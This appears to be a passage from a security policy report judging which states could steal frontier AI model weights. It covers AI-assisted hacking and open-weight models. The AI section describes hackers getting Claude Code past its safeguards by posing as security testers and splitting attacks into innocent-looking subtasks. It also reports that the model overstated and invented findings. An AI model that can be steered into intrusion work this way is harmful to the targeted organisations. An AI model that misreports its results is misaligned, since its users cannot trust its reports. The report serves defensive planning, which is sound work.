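The table applies the four conditions to an American developer with security at about RAND's SL4. Each entry is a rough judgement, with its confidence level in brackets.

| State or group | Technical skill | Access | Willingness | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes (high) | Probably (medium) | Probably (medium) | Yes (high) |
| Russia | Yes (high) | Probably (medium) | Uncertain (low) | Enough for limited use (low) |
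| United States | Yes (high) | Yes, by law (high) | Little reason to steal (medium) | Yes (high) |
| UK and other close allies | Some of them (medium) | Uncertain (low) | Unlikely (medium) | Enough for limited use (medium) |
| Israel | Yes (medium) | Uncertain (low) | Unlikely (low) | Enough for limited use (low) |
| North Korea | Partly (medium) | Some, through false job applicants (medium) | Possible (low) | Very little (low) |
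| Iran | Unlikely (medium) | Little sign of it (low) | Possible (low) | Very little (low) |
| Wealthy buyers of tools | Partly (low) | Uncertain (low) | Unknown | Varies |

### China and Russia

China comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The theft of Microsoft's signing key and the Salt Typhoon campaign are good evidence of its skill. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private networks, and says China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. Chinese companies already run their own large models, so they could run a stolen one.

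There is less public evidence about attackers gaining access through people. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), an annual review by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, cites a Finnish intelligence assessment from March 2026 which found that Russia and China were using network intrusions, traditional espionage and political influence campaigns against Finland's technology sector. AI developers should expect a similar mix of methods.

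The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The campaigns described earlier show that these companies want what American models can do, which is a motive for stealing weights. But a company that can get much of it by sending queries has less need for a risky break-in, and if Chinese models are only months behind, stolen weights would save only months.

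That argument is weakest for the most important models. Outsiders cannot distil a model that a company keeps for internal use, so they would have to build an equivalent or steal it. China would have most reason to commit its best teams to stealing these models.

There is little doubt about Russia's skill either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, the group that read Microsoft's email. The operator used Anthropic's model Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Russian intelligence is evidently willing to steal and study AI-related technology that bears on the war.

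The same operator got into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then redirected guests' traffic in order to infect their phones and laptops. This method could infect the devices of an AI developer's employees when they travel, without the attacker having to breach the developer's hardened network.

Russia's willingness to attack an AI developer is harder to judge. Its known targets suggest that the war in Ukraine occupies many of its good hacking teams, and stealing a general-purpose American model might be a much lower priority than stealing military plans. Russia could probably run a stolen model for its intelligence services, but it would need far more chips to compete with the leading developers than it can easily buy under export controls.

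### The United States, its allies and Israel

Both rankings put the United States first, but the US government is unlikely to steal from an American developer. It can get what it wants through courts, contracts and regulation, and a break-in would be a political disaster at home. A Chinese developer would have to treat the United States as its main threat, for the same reasons that an American developer treats China as its main threat.

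Britain is unlikely to try to steal the most valuable files of a leading American company, because doing so would endanger the intelligence partnership on which much of its own cyber power depends. Less skilled allies are even less likely to try. Allies do spy on each other, as GCHQ's operation against Belgacom shows, but GCHQ targeted Belgacom for the communications that passed through it. Attempts by allies would become more likely if their governments came to see the best models as vital to their security and the United States refused to share them.

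Israel probably has the skill, despite its low rank in the Belfer index. But it depends on American weapons and intelligence, which the U.S. Intelligence Community credits with helping Israel weaken Iran and its partners, and stealing from an American company would put that support at risk. Confidence in this judgment is low because Israel's operations are so often deniable that the public record contains little evidence of which ones it would refuse to attempt.

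### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the best example of a state that could use insiders to make up for weaker technical skill. Its government places IT workers with false identities in foreign companies, and the U.S. Intelligence Community judges that its growing use of such insiders threatens targets with stronger defences. The Independent, citing the UK's 2025 cyber review, reported that these workers were "almost certainly" targeting British firms by posing as freelancers from other countries.

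A new remote contractor at a company near SL4 might fail the vetting and, if hired, should have no access to the weights. But the contractor could still learn who does have access, what tools those people use and how they could be deceived. North Korea's hackers learned about several of Binance's developers in June 2026, about four months before they robbed the exchange.

Money isn't North Korea's main obstacle. Gabbard told Congress that the country probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, twice RAND's budget limit for a single OC5 operation. But it can't easily buy decades of access to telephone networks and suppliers. It also has few chips and little use for running an American model at the scale its developer does. According to the U.S. assessment, North Korea spies mainly to fill gaps in its weapons programmes. It might want a model's weights for that purpose, or to sell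 them. It has been building closer ties with both Russia and China, though Gabbard described cooperation among American adversaries as selective and mostly between pairs of states.

Iran looks the least likely of the four named adversaries to succeed. According to the U.S. assessment, Iranian hackers have been effective against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania. In March 2026 a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and copied 50 terabytes of data. If the claim is true, the group copied 25 times the size of a 2-terabyte model. That would show that bulk copying is possible where nothing limits it, but it would not show that Iran could get past a defence designed to stop it.

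### States that buy their tools

A rich state can buy hacking tools and services instead of training its own hackers. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord cites a Ukrainian study that forecasts the market for cyber mercenaries, private firms that sell intrusion tools and services, will triple by 2033. The study found little evidence that countries changed their behaviour after signing the Pall Mall Code of Practice, an international agreement on handling such tools. Spyware companies still operate or have infrastructure in seven of those countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The Accord's members compete for trust in their products, so they have an interest in stressing the danger, but government purchases do sustain the market.

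The rankings measure the trade in surveillance tools poorly. Belfer's indicator counts the surveillance companies that operate in a country, so it credits the country that hosts the seller, not the one that buys the tool. A government in the Gulf could buy a tool made in Europe or Israel without raising its score. The Ukrainian study's list also names host countries and not buyers.

Commercial spyware would be most useful against employees' phones, where a thief could read messages and learn who has access to what. It would not carry terabytes out of an isolated network. That would take people who had studied the target for months, and few companies could sell such a service or would risk American prosecution to do so. The market therefore probably enables several more states to mislead or spy on a developer's staff, but few more to steal terabytes of data from a developer at SL4.

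Tools also spread through leaks. *Going on the offensive* (Bogaciov, 2026) cites EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA reportedly developed and kept secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in 2017. Within weeks attackers had built it into the WannaCry ransomware, and it later appeared in NotPetya, destructive malware widely attributed to the Russian military. A leak on that scale can briefly give a weak state one of a top state's tools.

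### More governments on offence

The Belfer and IISS assessments also predate a change in policy. *Going on the Offensive* (Tan, 2026), an October article for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, describes a growing number of countries that are adding offensive capabilities to defensive ones and lowering the threshold for using them. The American strategy of March 2026 commits the government to both offensive and defensive operations. In August, a presidential memorandum set out a programme in which vetted private companies, under federal control, would conduct surveillance and effects operations against foreign cybercriminals.

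This makes old rankings less accurate, but it matters less for weight theft than it may seem to. Tan defines offensive operations as those that manipulate, deny, disrupt, degrade or destroy, which leaves out copying. A state could expand such forces considerably without getting better at long, quiet espionage. Still, the two kinds of work use the same exploits and many of the same people. American companies that train staff for operations against criminals will also enlarge the pool of experts whom other governments could try to hire.

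### AI that does skilled intrusion work

The largest change since 2022 is that AI can now do much of the work that once required a team of specialists. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human. The length of the tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, a rate of about 18-fold every two years.

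Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025, in which a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

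The hackers got Claude to help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

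In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review. At that pace, one person could in principle supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once.

During the campaign, Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't judge how well defended they were. Because the hackers were a well-resourced state group that used AI to do more, the campaign doesn't show that AI can make a weak state strong.

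Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It described a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose AI agents searched the software of network appliances for flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Suspected flaws are often false alarms, but the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. None of these operators had access to Anthropic's strongest models.

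A Russian-speaking criminal in the same report stole keys for several companies' models from an AI vendor's test system, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The hacker's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of the more than a dozen routes they tried failed. This is Anthropic's account of its own defences, and one criminal's failure proves little about what a state could do. Still, it suggests that AI makes it much easier to attack many AI companies than to reach their best-protected assets.

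Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in private, with no account for the developer to ban, so these models matter most to states that American companies refuse to serve. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best one for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Its maker, Z.ai, is among the companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distilling American models. If the agencies are right, anyone can already get some of the American models' ability without stealing their weights.

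Three months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, and about $85 with comparable closed models. On average, GLM-5.2 completed about 11 of the 32 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even completing every step would not show that a model could steal from a hardened developer.

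The Epoch AI researchers also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Fast patching, the usual advice, doesn't help before the update is available, but keeping the weights on a network without browsers would help.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. If so, AI mostly affects the first of the four conditions, although some governments may also be more willing to try if attacks take fewer resources.

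Unlike hospitals and ministries, AI developers can use their newest models to search their own systems for flaws months before anyone else has a comparable model, though they may not fix those flaws in time.

### A short list or a level of attacker

One response is to plan against a short list of states. The argument for this is that the best attackers' advantages over the rest have changed less than the headlines suggest. AI can find flaws and write exploits, but it doesn't supply agents inside a company, legal power over a supplier or years of access to telephone networks. RAND reserves OC5 for a handful of operations, and few governments would use one against an AI company. An American developer's list would start with China, then Russia, and include North Korea because of its insiders.

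With a short list of states, the security team can study how particular groups work, ask intelligence agencies about them, and prepare staff for the ways those governments approach and pressure people.

The opposing view is that developers should choose a level of attacker capability and build defences to stop it, whoever is behind the attack. Lists of capable states can be wrong, as the IISS verdict on North Korea showed, and purchased tools, leaks and open-weight models add further sources of error. Attribution may not correct these errors either. Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, so a list based on past attributions may gradually become less accurate.

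States that look unimportant individually can also matter together. A developer might estimate that China has a 10 per cent chance of a successful theft in a given year, and that each of seven states it left off the list has a 2 per cent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the seven succeeds is about 13 per cent, higher than China's.

The case for planning by level is stronger for building defences, because most defences work the same way against every attacker. A limit on how fast data can leave the building slows a Chinese thief and an Israeli one equally. How many states belong on the list also depends on the defences. At SL3, roughly where reviewers have placed OpenAI and Anthropic, RAND's descriptions imply that many foreign intelligence agencies could succeed. At SL4, the plausible thieves are mainly states that can mount an OC5 operation or keep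 trying for years. A developer therefore has to decide how secure it will be before it can write the short list, and to keep the list short it has to improve its security as attackers' tools get better.
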